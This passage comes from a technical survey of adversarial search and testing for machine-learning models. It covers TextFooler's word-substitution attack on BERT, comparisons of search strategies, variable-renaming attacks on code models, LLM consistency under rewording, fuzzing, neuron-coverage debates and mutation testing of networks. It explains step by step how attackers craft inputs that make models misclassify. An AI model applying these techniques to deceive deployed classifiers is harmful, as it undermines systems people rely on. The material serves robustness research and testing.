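where F_Y is the probability the model gives to class Y. If deleting w makes the model switch to another class Z, TextFooler adds the rise in that class's probability, F_Z(X without w) − F_Z(X). With two classes, this doubles the importance. A deletion that lowers the probability from 0.90 to 0.51 has an importance of 0.39, while one that lowers it to 0.49 has an importance of 0.82.

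The second stage goes as follows:

1. Drop common words such as "the" and "when" from the ranking.
2. Take the highest-ranked word left and list up to 50 close synonyms.
3. Discard any synonym that is a different part of speech or changes the meaning of the text too much, according to automatic checks.
4. Query the model with each remaining synonym in place. If any of them causes an error, return the one that best preserves the meaning.
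5. Otherwise, keep the synonym that lowers the probability of the correct class the most, if any does, and go on to the next word.

The checks run on the searcher's own computer, so rejecting a synonym uses no queries. But the ranking uses a query on every word, even the common ones that TextFooler then drops.

Suppose a classifier gives the review "The plot is thin but the acting is superb" a 0.86 probability of being positive. The numbers in this example are invented.

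| Word deleted | Probability of "positive" | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| superb | 0.38 | 0.96 |
| but | 0.74 | 0.12 |
| acting | 0.80 | 0.06 |
| plot | 0.85 | 0.01 |
| the, is, the, is (one at a time) | 0.86 | 0.00 |
| thin | 0.93 | −0.07 |

The ranking takes ten queries, including one for the original sentence. The searcher starts with "superb" and tries "excellent" (0.88), "terrific" (0.79) and "splendid" (0.62). None causes an error, so the searcher keeps "splendid", which has the lowest score. The next word, "but", is too common to change. For "acting", the searcher tries "performance" (0.58) and "performing" (0.47), and "performing" makes the classifier label the review negative. The result, "The plot is thin but the performing is splendid", took 15 queries and two changes.

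The example also shows a weakness of deletion ranking. The word "thin" comes last because deleting it makes the review more positive, yet replacing it with "flimsy" might have lowered the probability a good deal. The effect of deleting a word is only a rough guide to the effect of replacing it. Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi (2021), in *A Strong Baseline for Query Efficient Attacks in a Black Box Setting*, add that deleting a word changes the meaning of the sentence, so the score could fall either because the word mattered or because the sentence no longer made sense.

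Even so, TextFooler was very effective against BERT, a leading language model of the time:

| Texts | Average words | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Words changed | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews (MR) | 20 | 86.0% | 11.5% | 16.7% | 166 |
| Long film reviews (IMDB) | 215 | 90.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% | 1,134 |
| Real and fake news articles | 885 | 97.8% | 19.3% | 11.7% | 4,403 |

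### Where substitutes come from

The simplest source of replacement words is a reference work such as WordNet, which lists English synonyms, or HowNet, which describes words by their basic units of meaning. But many words have several senses, and a synonym for one sense may be nonsense where the word is used in another. In one of TextFooler's failures, "One man shows the ransom money to the other" became "One man testify the ransom money to the other".

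TextFooler takes synonyms from word vectors, which are lists of numbers that place words with similar uses close together. Ordinary vectors don't distinguish synonyms from antonyms well, because words like "good" and "bad" appear in similar sentences. Jin and colleagues therefore used vectors adjusted for finding synonyms, and accepted only words whose vectors had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to the original word's vector.

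One way to find a replacement for a word is to blank it out and have a masked language model fill the gap. Li, Ni and colleagues (2024), in *Deceiving Question-Answering Models*, prefer this to fixed synonym lists because the suggestions depend on the context. But a word can fit the context and still change the meaning, as when "awful" replaces "superb" in "the acting is superb". These suggestions therefore need a separate check on meaning.

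The searcher can also misspell a word. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *SEEM*, list four character edits: insertion, substitution, deletion and transposition. Applied to "superb", these might produce "supperb", "suparb", "supeb" and "supreb", respectively. People can usually still read the misspelled word, but a language model may split it into unfamiliar fragments.

Most searches check the meaning of the whole text with a sentence encoder, a model that turns each text into a vector. They reject a mutated text if its vector is too far from the original's. TextFooler compares each candidate with the original text according to its written description, but with the current text according to its pseudocode. Comparing with the current text could let the meaning drift a little further with every replacement.

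Neither check is reliable, so researchers also ask people to judge the results. Jin and colleagues give an example from a task where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another. "A kid is running" follows from a sentence about a kid in a red hat who is running, but "a girl is running" does not. If the search replaces "kid" with "girl" and the model changes its answer, the new answer is correct, so the search has not found an error.

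Weaker checks also make an attack look stronger. When Jin and colleagues removed the sentence check, BERT's accuracy on short film reviews fell to 6.2% instead of 11.5%, and the attack needed 131 queries instead of 166. But the texts got worse. In a line calling some animated faces "very expressive", the attack produced the odd "very affective" with the check and the ungrammatical "very diction" without it.

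### Comparing searches on the same candidates

Yoo and colleagues wanted to know how much the search method itself matters, so they ran several methods on identical candidates with identical checks. They tested two models on up to three datasets, with three sources of substitutes, for a total of 15 settings. Besides deletion ranking, the methods included:

- Greedy search, which tests every substitute for every word before each change and keeps the best.
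- Beam search, which does the same but carries several of the best texts forward instead of one.
- A genetic algorithm for text, similar to GenAttack, with a population of 60.
- Particle swarm optimisation, another population method, which combines each text with the best ones found so far.

For deletion ranking, the number of queries grows in proportion to the length of the text, while for greedy and beam search it grows with the square of the length. The table shows success rates against BERT on Yelp reviews, with the average number of queries per successful attack in brackets.

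| Search method | Word vectors | WordNet | HowNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random word order | 29.9% (61) | 53.9% (118) | 72.3% (279) |
| Deletion ranking | 33.7% (189) | 54.3% (238) | 91.9% (364) |
| Greedy search | 39.5% (810) | 63.2% (1,480) | 93.2% (3,668) |
| Beam search, eight texts | 42.7% (5,546) | 67.3% (9,674) | 95.6% (19,810) |
| Genetic algorithm | 37.6% (5,098) | 62.1% (8,257) | 89.3% (11,015) |
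| Particle swarm | 47.2% (20,279) | 74.9% (28,971) | 96.6% (62,346) |

The genetic algorithm used more queries than the eight-text beam search in 11 of the 15 settings and succeeded more often in only one. In that setting, it succeeded on two more of the 500 reviews, a lead of 0.4 percentage points. Particle swarm optimisation outperformed beam search by 1.2 points on average but needed about six times as many queries. Yoo and colleagues recommend beam search for short texts and word ranking for long ones.

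The source of substitutes made a much larger difference. Switching from word vectors to HowNet raised beam search's success rate from 42.7% to 95.6%. Even changing words in random order with HowNet beat the best search with word vectors by 25 percentage points. When a new attack combines a new search method with a looser candidate set, a higher success rate is therefore almost no evidence that the search method is better.

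Papers often compared attacks that searched different sets of texts. Jin and colleagues reported that TextFooler succeeded on 95.8% of texts in one dataset, compared with 70.0% for an earlier genetic algorithm. But TextFooler filtered its texts with a sentence encoder, while the genetic algorithm used a language model. Yoo and colleagues mention a worse case, a paper that claimed to beat the same genetic algorithm with an attack that did not check whether its changes preserved meaning.

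The two papers' results also seem to conflict about how much it matters which words the attack tries first. When Jin and colleagues replaced deletion ranking with a random order, BERT's accuracy under attack on short reviews rose from 11.5% to 68.3%. Across Yoo and colleagues' 15 settings, deletion ranking beat random order by a median of only 1.7 points. The results probably differ because Jin and colleagues held the share of changed words fixed, whereas Yoo and colleagues let the search continue through the whole text. As in the eight-position example, a good ranking mainly reduces the number of changes needed, so it matters most when changes are limited.

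### Saving queries on text

BinarySelect uses repeated halving to rank words with fewer queries. Maheshwary and colleagues instead rank words by taking the weight that a surrogate model, trained on different data, gives to each word and multiplying it by the largest fall in the target's score among a sample of substitutes. To choose the sample, they give each candidate text a five-bit code that tends to be the same for similar texts, and query only one text per code. A word therefore needs at most 32 queries, however many substitutes it has. They compared their method with each earlier attack on that attack's own candidate set, as Yoo and colleagues recommend. On average it used 75% fewer queries, while the success rate fell by less than 2%.

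*BufferSearch* (Lv, Wang and colleagues, 2023) saves queries in the second stage by learning from earlier texts. It records how much each replacement lowered the score, then uses a statistical test to skip replacements that have done poorly. This cut queries by 32.6% on average. The method suits text because a word such as "superb" plays a similar part in many reviews, whereas a pixel at a given position usually shows something different from one photograph to the next.

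### Source code

Source code avoids much of the difficulty with meaning, because some edits provably leave a program's behaviour unchanged. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Robust in Understanding Code Against Semantics-Preserving Mutations?*, use five:

| Edit | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Rename a variable | `total = total + n` | `kite = kite + n` (and at every other use) |
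| Mirror a comparison | `n % 2 == 0` | `0 == n % 2` |
| Swap two branches | `if a:` first, `else:` second | `if not a:` second, `else:` first |
| Convert a loop | `for n in nums:` | `while i < len(nums):` with a counter |
| Unroll a loop | Loop runs to the end | Loop stops early, with the last pass written out after it |

*Natural Attack for Pre-trained Models of Code* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) presents ALERT, an attack that only renames variables. A masked language model generates new names for each local variable, and ALERT keeps the 30 most similar to the original. It might rename `buffer` to `queue`, for example. To rank the variables, ALERT masks each use of a name separately and adds up the drops in the score, so a name that appears often can rank highly even if each use has little effect. It then tries the new names greedily, changing all uses of a variable at once. If that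 fails, it runs a genetic algorithm.

The table shows success rates against the CodeBERT model. MHM is an earlier attack that picks names at random, and Yang and colleagues gave it the same candidate names as ALERT.

| Task | Model's accuracy before | MHM | ALERT, greedy stage only | ALERT, both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does this function have a security flaw? | 63.76% | 35.66% | 49.42% | 53.62% |
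| Do these two programs do the same thing? | 96.97% | 20.05% | 23.20% | 27.79% |
| Who wrote this program? | 90.35% | 19.27% | 30.28% | 35.78% |

The genetic algorithm's gain of 4 to 6 points doesn't conflict with the results of Yoo and colleagues, because the algorithm runs only where the greedy stage has failed and so can only add successes. Testing whether it is a good use of queries would require comparing it with a longer greedy search or a beam search given the same number of queries.

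Renaming variables doesn't change a program's behaviour, so the correct answer for the first two tasks stays the same. This is less clear for the third task, identifying the author, because programmers have habits in naming variables, which makes the names evidence of who wrote the program. A changed prediction after the original names are removed is therefore not necessarily an error.

*HEJ-Robust*, a 2026 benchmark for automatic program repair, applies eight behaviour-preserving edits to Java programs. It uses the naming method of Yang and colleagues to choose natural names, so that a drop in performance isn't merely due to strange ones.

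### Do language models give the same answer when the wording changes?

Researchers have used the same loop to test the safety training of large language models. The studies below address the simpler question of whether a model's answer changes when an edit preserves the meaning. They apply fixed or random edits without a score to guide them, so they show how common errors are before any search begins.

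In *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026) had models predict the output of short Python programs. The researchers then either restructured the programs, for example by converting loops or adding code that never runs, or renamed the variables using common names from other projects.

| Model | Original programs | Restructured | Variables renamed |
|---|---|---|---|
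| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.24% | 95.79% | 98.37% |
| GPT-5.2 | 99.24% | 76.40% | 75.75% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 97.20% | 87.92% | 93.88% |
| DeepSeek R1 distilled, 8B | 66.13% | 61.66% | 61.25% |
| Qwen2.5 Instruct, 7B | 42.63% | 42.98% | 40.50% |

GPT-5.2's fall of about 23 points may have little to do with the edits themselves, so it is not clear evidence of fragility. In another experiment, Spiess and colleagues changed only the instructions, asking models to track data types and possible crashes. GPT-5.2's accuracy on the original programs and inputs fell from 99.12% to 76.17%, almost exactly its accuracy on the edited programs. The model may have memorised the published benchmark in its usual form, or something else about the first run may have been different. Gemini 3 Pro stayed above 99% under the new instructions.

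With programs, a tester can also make changes that alter the correct answer, because running the program gives the new answer. Spiess and colleagues tried ten new inputs for each of 684 programs. GPT-5 Nano was right on 96.61% of these inputs, but it got all ten right for 82.75% of the programs. For Gemini 3 Pro, the figures were 99.36% and 97.16%.

Orvalho and Kwiatkowska report much larger drops. After loop unrolling, GPT-5.2 fell from 97.1% to 29.0% on one benchmark, and Gemini 3 from 100% to 29.6%. These drops probably come mostly from counting programs without a loop that the edit could unroll as failures. All nine models they tested, weak and strong, kept between 24% and 33% of their original score, as would happen if only about three programs in ten had such a loop.

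*Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence for questions in ordinary language. It tested 13 models, including GPT-4.1 and six sizes of Qwen-3, on two sets of factual questions and two of mathematics problems. A language model reworded each question, and two automatic checks removed rewordings that changed the meaning. Reviewers of about 1,250 pairs of questions agreed that 92% to 98% of the pairs had exactly the same meaning. The models ran without random sampling, so differences between answers should come from the wording.

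Average accuracy usually changed by less than 5 points, although results on many individual questions improved or worsened. The small model Qwen-3 1.7B got 16.9% of one set of factual questions right in their original wording. Scoring each question by the model's most common result across rewordings also gave 16.9%, yet the two results differed for 23% of the questions, for instance because one was right and the other wrong. Larger models were more consistent. On grade-school mathematics problems, the share of questions with conflicting results fell from 48% for the smallest Qwen-3 model to 16% for the largest.

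Some of the conflicts must come from faulty rewordings, since one bad version is enough to make a whole set conflict. Faghih and colleagues repeated the analysis with stricter checks and reached the same conclusions. *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) found a similar pattern in four systems that answer questions about pathology slides. Rewording had no detectable effect on accuracy but changed 8% to 23% of answers.

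Results like these suggest that a search over wordings would often be easy. GPT-4.1 solved 94.0% of the grade-school problems as originally written, and 15.05% of the problems had conflicting results across wordings. So for between 9% and 15% of the problems, it was right on the original and wrong on at least one rewording. A tester could have found those errors by trying the rewordings one after another, without any ranking or score.

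## How the search relates to software fuzzing and mutation testing

Fuzzing, the software-testing counterpart to guided mutation, got its name from a class project that began in 1988. Barton Miller's team at the University of Wisconsin fed random input to UNIX utilities and crashed 25% to 33% of those they tested.

Mutation testing sounds similar but has a different purpose. A fuzzer changes the input and leaves the program alone, in order to make the program fail. In mutation testing, the tester changes the program and leaves the tests alone, to find out whether the tests would catch a mistake in the code. Each altered copy of the program is a mutant. Take this program, which sets the price of a ticket:

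```
def price(age):
    if age >= 65: return 5
    return 10
```

Suppose one test checks that a 30-year-old pays 10 and another checks that a 70-year-old pays 5. The tester makes three mutants and runs both tests on each.

| Change to the program | Price at age 30 | Price at age 70 | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| `return 5` becomes `return 6` | 10 | 6 | yes |
| `return 10` becomes `return 11` | 11 | 5 | yes |
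| `>=` becomes `>` | 10 | 5 | no |

A test detects, or "kills", a mutant if the mutant's output differs from the original's. The mutation score is the share of mutants that the tests detect, here two out of three. The surviving mutant shows a gap in the tests, neither of which uses an age of exactly 65. Adding a test with that age, for which the original returns 5 and the mutant returns 10, raises the score to three out of three.

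No test can detect a mutant that behaves exactly like the original. Changing `age >= 65` to `age > 64`, for example, makes no difference for whole-number ages. *Provably Lossless Acceleration of DNN Mutation Testing via Memoization* (Ghanbari, Greenman and colleagues, 2026) leaves such equivalent mutants out of the score. Recognising them is hard in general, because the tester has to rule out a difference on every possible input.

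### What a fuzzer keeps

The basic loop of guided mutation follows a single input, whereas many fuzzers keep a pool of them. Rajpal, Blum and Singh (2017), in *Not all bytes are equal*, describe how the popular fuzzer AFL works:

1. Take a file from the pool.
2. Change it, for instance by flipping one, two or four bits, adding a small number to a byte, or writing in a value that often causes trouble. After trying these small changes, AFL combines between 2 and 128 of them at a time, and may also delete or copy whole sections.
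3. Run the program on the new file and record which parts of the code run.
4. If the program crashes, save the file as a failure.
5. If the file makes new code run, or changes how often a known piece of code runs, add it to the pool.

AFL uses novelty where the basic loop uses a margin, because an ordinary program either crashes or doesn't and so has no margin. *NEUZZ* (She, Pei and colleagues, 2018) describes bug-finding as maximising a function that is flat almost everywhere, with a few very sharp jumps. Most fuzzers of this kind therefore try to reach as much code as possible, since they can't find a bug in code that never runs.

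Suppose a program reaches a faulty line only if four particular bytes all have the right values. If the fuzzer gets no feedback until all four are right, it faces 256⁴, or about 4.3 billion, combinations. But if the program checks the bytes one at a time, each correct byte leads to new code. The fuzzer keeps the input that reached the new code and works on the next byte, so it needs at most 4 × 256 = 1,024 tries. She et al. used this method on a set of planted bugs, after modifying the programs to compare the bytes separately.

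### Which bytes to change

The figure of 1,024 tries holds only if the fuzzer already knows where the four bytes are. Rajpal and colleagues point out that a few bytes in a file's header often determine which code runs, while the raw data in the rest of the file mostly passes through the same short loops. A fuzzer that picks bytes at random wastes most of its runs changing that data.

The "neural byte sieve" uses a recurrent neural network to estimate how useful it would be to change each byte of a new file. The network is trained on a 24-hour run of AFL, using the changes that reached code the seed file did not. AFL still proposes changes at random, but the sieve discards those that touch too few promising bytes, without running them. Half of the time, the fuzzer may ignore the sieve, so that it also explores bytes the network has underrated.

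Twelve versions of the network were tried on four programs. The table shows the share of each program's code that the fuzzer reached in 24 hours.

| Program | Reads | AFL alone | Best version | Versions that beat AFL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| readelf | Program files | 12.20% | 13.46% | 10 of 12 |
| readpng | Images | 2.20% | 2.43% | 12 of 12 |
| mupdf | PDF documents | 11.63% | 11.80% | 3 of 12 |
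| libxml | XML | 2.09% | 2.11% | 10 of 12, by no more than 0.02 points |

With the sieve, AFL also found more than 20 distinct crashes in readelf and about 110 in libxml. Without it, AFL found none in readelf and about 80 in libxml. The sieve didn't help with PDF files, probably because they are long and the network can take several seconds to process one.

These gains are overstated because the results are averages per running copy of the fuzzer. AFL alone ran 16 copies on a 16-core machine, while the version with the sieve ran eight and reserved the other eight cores for the neural network. Each copy with the sieve therefore had twice the computing power, in addition to the 24 hours of data collection and 12 hours of training.

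NEUZZ uses gradients to choose which bytes of a file to change. It trains a small neural network on about 2,000 files from an hour of running the fuzzer AFL, to predict which jumps between blocks of code a file will trigger. It then picks a jump that no file has triggered and computes how strongly each byte affects the network's prediction for that jump. NEUZZ changes the bytes with the largest gradients, first in the direction of the gradient and then against it, through the whole range of values. It starts with a few bytes and moves on to larger and larger groups, the opposite of Square Attack's schedule. Whenever a changed file reaches new code in the real program, NEUZZ trains the network on that file too.

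NEUZZ uses a surrogate model of the program it tests, much as GreedyPixel uses a surrogate to rank pixels. She et al. report that NEUZZ found 60 bugs in six real programs in 24 hours, compared with 29 for AFL.

### From lines of code to neurons

Code coverage is little help in testing a neural network, because nearly the same code runs for every input and the network's behaviour depends on its weights. *DeepXplore* (2017) therefore introduced neuron coverage, the share of neurons whose output exceeds a threshold for at least one test input. Suppose a network has four neurons and the threshold is 0.25. One image produces outputs of 0.9, 0.1, 0 and 0.4, so it covers the first and fourth neurons. A second image produces 0.1, 0.6, 0 and 0.5, so it adds the second neuron and raises coverage from 50% to 75%. A coverage-guided fuzzer would keep the second image even if the network classified it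 correctly.

*Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes several later, finer coverage measures. One, k-multisection coverage, divides the range of each neuron's outputs on the training data into k sections and counts how many the tests reach. Another, neuron boundary coverage, counts outputs outside that range.

All of these measures require the outputs of individual neurons, so fuzzing guided by neuron coverage needs access to the model's internals and is not a black-box method. Query-only searches such as DeepSearch cannot use these measures.

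TensorFuzz and DeepHunter apply the whole fuzzing loop, including the seed pool, to neural networks. TensorFuzz adds random noise to an input and keeps the result if the network's internal activity differs enough from all the activity recorded so far. DeepHunter transforms the whole image, for example by rotating it or changing its brightness, and keeps the result if coverage rises. Both have to choose which input to change next, but not which positions within it to change.

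Vekariya, Faghih and Pretschner (2026), in *FuzzInsight*, compare the two rules for choosing. TensorFuzz draws at random from six candidates, the five newest inputs in the pool and one drawn from the whole pool. At least five-sixths of its choices therefore go to the newest inputs. DeepHunter instead gives an input that it has already mutated g times the selection probability

P = 1 − g/γ,

until P reaches a fixed minimum. With γ at 20 and a minimum of 0.1, a new input has a probability of 1, which falls to 0.75 after five mutations and 0.5 after ten, and stays at 0.1 from the eighteenth onwards.

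### The dispute over neuron coverage

The argument for neuron coverage comes from ordinary software testing, where a test can't expose a fault in a line it never runs. *DeepXplore* reports that all 10,000 MNIST test images covered only 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons in three networks. On this view, even a large test set leaves much of a network's behaviour untested.

*Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites an experiment in which 25 random inputs brought neuron coverage close to 100%, and adds that errors remain even after coverage is complete. The two results probably differ because the experiments used different networks and thresholds. This dependence on the threshold is a problem, since a tester could make coverage look complete or poor by changing it.

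*Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) reviews 19 empirical studies, most of them critical of coverage-guided testing. Li and colleagues (2019) found no significant correlation between neuron coverage and the rate of errors on natural inputs. They concluded that high-coverage test sets exposed errors mainly because the inputs had been changed adversarially. Harel-Canada and colleagues found that increasing coverage could make the inputs less natural and the resulting errors less varied in class. Two further studies found that gradient attacks exposed more errors than coverage-guided fuzzers did. Coverage was also found to have only a limited correlation with robustness in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019).

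Other studies are more favourable. Neuron coverage does respond to variety in a test set. Yan and colleagues found that, among test sets of equal size, it rose with the number of classes, at least while that number was small. A 2025 study by Zhou and colleagues found that some coverage measures rose with the error rate, but not reliably across datasets and test set sizes.

The evidence is also better for surprise coverage, which measures how unusual a network's internal response is compared with its responses to the training data. Yan and colleagues found that it rose with the share of adversarial examples in a test set, while measures based on the outputs of single neurons did not. Wang and colleagues found that one version of it was the best of the measures they compared for ordering tests to reveal errors early.

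On balance, the critics are right about simple neuron coverage, because the analogy with code fails. A faulty line of code causes no harm until it runs, but a network's errors usually come from slight shifts in the outputs of many neurons that were already active. The linear model in the eight-position example has no hidden neurons, so no mutation could raise its coverage, yet it has errors close to the seed.

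### Fuzzing networks in 2026

Vekariya and colleagues tested seven coverage measures with three rules for choosing seeds on four image datasets, running each combination for 15,000 rounds. They started from all the test images that the network classified correctly and applied changes such as fog, blur and altered contrast, without limiting the perturbation's norm. Several of their measures use only the network's last layer, which has one output per class. The simplest, latent space class dispersion (LSCD), uses the distance between an image's last-layer outputs and the average for its class. A searcher could in principle compute LSCD without seeing inside the model, but would need the model's raw class scores and its training data.

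The table shows three of the searches on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images in 100 classes. Before fuzzing, the original test images covered 44.9% of neurons and 61.9% of k-multisection ranges.

| Measure guiding the search | Neuron coverage reached | k-multisection coverage reached | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | 63.1% | 74.9% | 40 hours |
| k-multisection coverage | 63.7% | 75.8% | 156 hours |
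| LSCD | 66.2% | 79.8% | 2 hours |

Vekariya and colleagues found that searching for inputs that increase neuron coverage achieved less of it than a search guided by something else, and the same was true of k-multisection coverage. They present this as a reason to use the measures that need less computation. But the guidance may also have made little difference, and any long series of blurred and fogged images might have covered about as much. Their experiment can't test this because it has no unguided search for comparison.

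LSCD may also be a "coverage" measure in name only. The fuzzer keeps a mutated image if it lies further from its class average than the image it came from. The basic loop makes the same comparison, but uses the margin instead of the distance from the class average.

The rule for choosing seeds mattered more. Vekariya and colleagues found that, on average, 7.0% of the original images led to at least one error under TensorFuzz's rule and 64.6% under DeepHunter's. Their own rule, which moves on once the fuzzer has mutated the descendants of an original image about 100 times, reached 77.6%.

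On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, the rule proposed by Vekariya and colleagues used only about 48% of the seeds, as did DeepHunter's. They suggest that many SVHN images fail to trigger new coverage. A simpler explanation is that there were 24,166 seeds and only 15,000 rounds. If each round mutates one seed, no rule could use more than about 62% of them.

The choice of seeds also affected how useful the errors were for retraining. After retraining on fuzzed CIFAR-100 images, the network's accuracy on other fuzzed images rose by 84.1 percentage points with the new rule, 77.4 with DeepHunter's and 24.0 with TensorFuzz's. Retraining on TensorFuzz's narrow selection also cut accuracy on the original test images by 42.8 points. The fuzzed images used for retraining and testing were made with the same kinds of change, so the gains may not carry over to other kinds.

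In *Tensor-Based Batch Fuzzing with Adaptive Perturbation Scaling for Deep Neural Networks*, Zhang and Sui (2026) speed up the fuzzing loop by mutating and testing up to 199 images at once on a graphics processor. Their fuzzer gives each input in its pool a weight, 10 for reaching a new neuron and 100 for causing an error, and draws inputs in proportion to these weights. Some of its mutations use the model's gradient, so it also requires access to the model's internals.

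On three traffic-sign networks, the batched fuzzer found 73,316 errors, compared with 19,229 for a version that tests one image at a time. Both covered 100% of the neurons, so neuron coverage did not reflect the nearly fourfold difference in errors found. Once coverage was complete, it could no longer guide either search.

The error counts also call for caution. The batched fuzzer's reported speed was 407.3 mutated inputs per second, or about 73,300 over three one-minute runs, which is almost exactly the number of errors (73,316). Either nearly every input it tested was an error, or the speed figure counts only errors. Because errors go back into the pool with a high weight, many are probably small variations on one another, so the total doesn't show how many separate weaknesses the fuzzer found.

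### Mutants of a neural network

Mutation testing is another way to judge a set of test inputs. Guo, Tao and colleagues describe a comparison by Jahangirova and colleagues in which mutation scores were more sensitive to the share of errors in a test set than neuron coverage or surprise measures were.

To make mutants of a network, a tester can alter the trained weights or neurons directly. Ghanbari and colleagues use four kinds of change from a tool called DeepMutation:

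- Gaussian fuzzing adds random noise to weights.
- Weight shuffling rearranges the weights on a neuron's incoming connections.
- Neuron effect blocking stops a neuron from influencing the next layer.
- Neuron activation inversion flips the sign of a neuron's activation.

By default, DeepMutation alters 1% of the network's neurons. The mutant otherwise has the same weights as the original, so if the two classify a test image differently, the alteration must be the cause.

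The tester can also change the code that defines or trains the network, then train the mutant from scratch. Detecting the change is harder here because training is partly random. Two networks trained with identical code but different random numbers will classify some images differently, so a single difference doesn't show that the code change had any effect.

One solution is to train several copies of both versions and compare the two groups. Suppose 20 copies of the original average 97.0% accuracy on the test set, and accuracy typically varies by 0.4 points between copies. If 20 copies of the mutant average 96.8% with the same spread, the gap could easily be due to chance, and the mutant survives. If they average 95.5%, the gap is too large to be plausibly due to chance, so the tests detect the mutant. The result depends on the whole test set, so no single image kills the mutant.

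Computation time is the main obstacle even without retraining, since every mutant has to process every test input. Mure, the system by Ghanbari and colleagues, saves time by reusing the outputs of the layers that come before the first alteration. For example, if a network has ten layers that each take the same time to run, and 100 mutants all have changes that begin in the seventh layer, running them separately takes 1,000 layer computations per image. Mure runs the first six layers once and the last four 100 times, for a total of 406.

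Real mutants often change earlier layers, so less computation can be reused. On 15 networks, Mure cut computation by an average of 44.54%, and Ghanbari and colleagues prove that it leaves the mutation score unchanged. Two approximate methods saved more, 63.59% and 88.97%, but introduced errors into the score. Mure saves less as the tester alters more neurons, because the first alteration then tends to come earlier, but it still saved over 20% with 5% of neurons altered. Mure can't help with retrained mutants, because their weights usually differ from the first layer onwards.

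### Searching for disagreement

Differential testing, which compares two programs that should behave alike, connects mutation testing to guided mutation. DeepXplore compared models this way with full access to them, and DAEGEN's disagreement score later did so using only queries.

DeepXplore starts from an image on which several networks agree and picks one network to separate from the rest. If F₁, F₂ and so on are the probabilities that the networks give to the agreed class, and network j is the one to separate, it maximises

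(sum of Fᵢ over all other networks) − λ₁Fⱼ + λ₂n,

where n is the output of a neuron that no test has yet activated, and the constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the weight of each goal. Suppose three networks give "duck" probabilities of 0.90, 0.88 and 0.91, and DeepXplore tries to separate the third. With λ₁ at 1 and the neuron term left out, the score is 0.87. If a change to the image moves the probabilities to 0.89, 0.87 and 0.40, the score rises to 1.36. DeepXplore finds such changes by following the gradient, subject to constraints that the tester sets, such as allowing only changes in lighting.

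*DeepXplore* presents the neuron term as a way to make the inputs more diverse, but it measures diversity as the inputs' average distance from the seed. Twenty nearly identical images would count as highly diverse if they were all far from the seed, so this measure can't show that the term makes the inputs differ from one another.

DLFuzz needs only one network. It compares the network's prediction for a mutated image with its prediction for the seed, and follows the gradient to raise the scores of rival classes, lower the score of the original class and activate more neurons. Without the neuron term, following the gradient is close to lowering the margin.

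Differential testing doesn't need a realistic seed. *Black Boxes, White Noise* (Farmahinifarahani and Lopes, 2023) fed random noise to pairs of classifiers to find out whether they did the same job. Comparing how the two models ranked their outputs gave the right answer 94% of the time. Noise suits the paper's goal of detecting stolen or copied models, which only requires measuring how closely the outputs match. It is less suitable for finding errors because a picture of noise has no correct label.

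A mutant can also serve as the second model. If a mutant survives every image in a test set, the tester can run the basic loop from one of those images, using a disagreement score like DAEGEN's. If the loop finds an image that the original labels "duck" and the mutant labels "goose", that image detects the mutant, and adding it to the test set raises the mutation score. This search is easier than it would be for the ticket program, because two networks usually differ slightly in their probabilities long before their answers differ, and the score can use those differences to guide the search. The ticket program's prices differ from its mutant's only at age 65, so the prices at other ages can't guide a search.

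Such an image is evidence about the tests, but not necessarily about the model. The original may well be right and the mutant wrong, since the mutant's weights have been damaged. The tester still needs the correct label to find errors in the original.

Vekariya and colleagues describe DL-MSGen, a 2026 tool that generates test images by directly maximising the mutation score. They say it raises the score and makes the model more robust after retraining, but that running so many mutants still takes a lot of computation. Making the mutants also requires the model's weights or training code, although the search for disagreement needs only queries.

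## Judging the results: valid failures, fair query counts and estimates of robustness

A mutated input with a negative margin exposes an error only if the seed's correct answer still applies to it. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, split this condition in two. The input must be valid, meaning a person could confidently give it one of the task's labels, and that label must be the seed's. A picture of a car is invalid for an animal classifier, although the classifier will still label it as some animal. If a search turns a handwritten 5 into a clear 6, the result is valid, but its correct label has changed, so a model that answers "6" is right.

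### Distance as a stand-in for judgement

A person can't check every query, so most searches limit the distance from the seed and assume that the correct answer stays the same within that limit. But a change of the same size can be easier to see on some images than on others. Matos Júnior and colleagues show a handwritten digit and a photograph of a duck with changes of increasing l2 length. At lengths of 5 and 10, the noise is obvious on the digit and much harder to notice on the duck.

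The number of pixels explains most of this. A change of length 5, spread evenly, moves each of the digit's 784 pixels by 0.18 on the 0-to-1 scale. In a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, it moves each colour value by only 0.013, or about three brightness levels out of 255. The spread matters too. Changing just 25 colour values from 0 to 1 also gives a length of 5, and those dots would stand out on a dark background.

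A change can be noticeable without altering the correct label. A 5 covered in grey speckle looks tampered with, but it is still a 5. Mahmood, Rathbun and colleagues observe that attacks on MNIST use l-infinity limits as high as 0.2 or 0.3, probably because people can still read the digits. An attacker who has to get past a human reader needs changes that go unnoticed, but a developer counting errors only needs the correct label to stay the same.

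### What people see in generated images

Riccio and Tonella tested five tools that generate misclassified images. DeepXplore and DLFuzz change pixels, Sinvad and Feature Perturbations change a picture's representation inside a generative model, and DeepJanus redraws the outline of a digit. Each tool produced 100 images from the digit 5 on MNIST and 100 on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers. On ImageNet, every tool except DeepJanus produced 20 images from pictures of pizza.

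Riccio and Tonella recruited 220 people online and had two of them label each image, with an option for images that showed no digit or no real object. They then discarded the images on which the two people disagreed about validity. In the table, "label kept" is the share of valid images to which people still gave the seed's label.

| Tool | MNIST, valid | Label kept | SVHN, valid | Label kept | ImageNet, valid | Label kept |
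|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 81% | 92% | 77% | 79% | 90% | 94% |
| DLFuzz | 100% | 99% | 96% | 50% | 100% | 95% |
| Sinvad | 100% | 58% | 90% | 9% | 60% | 83% |
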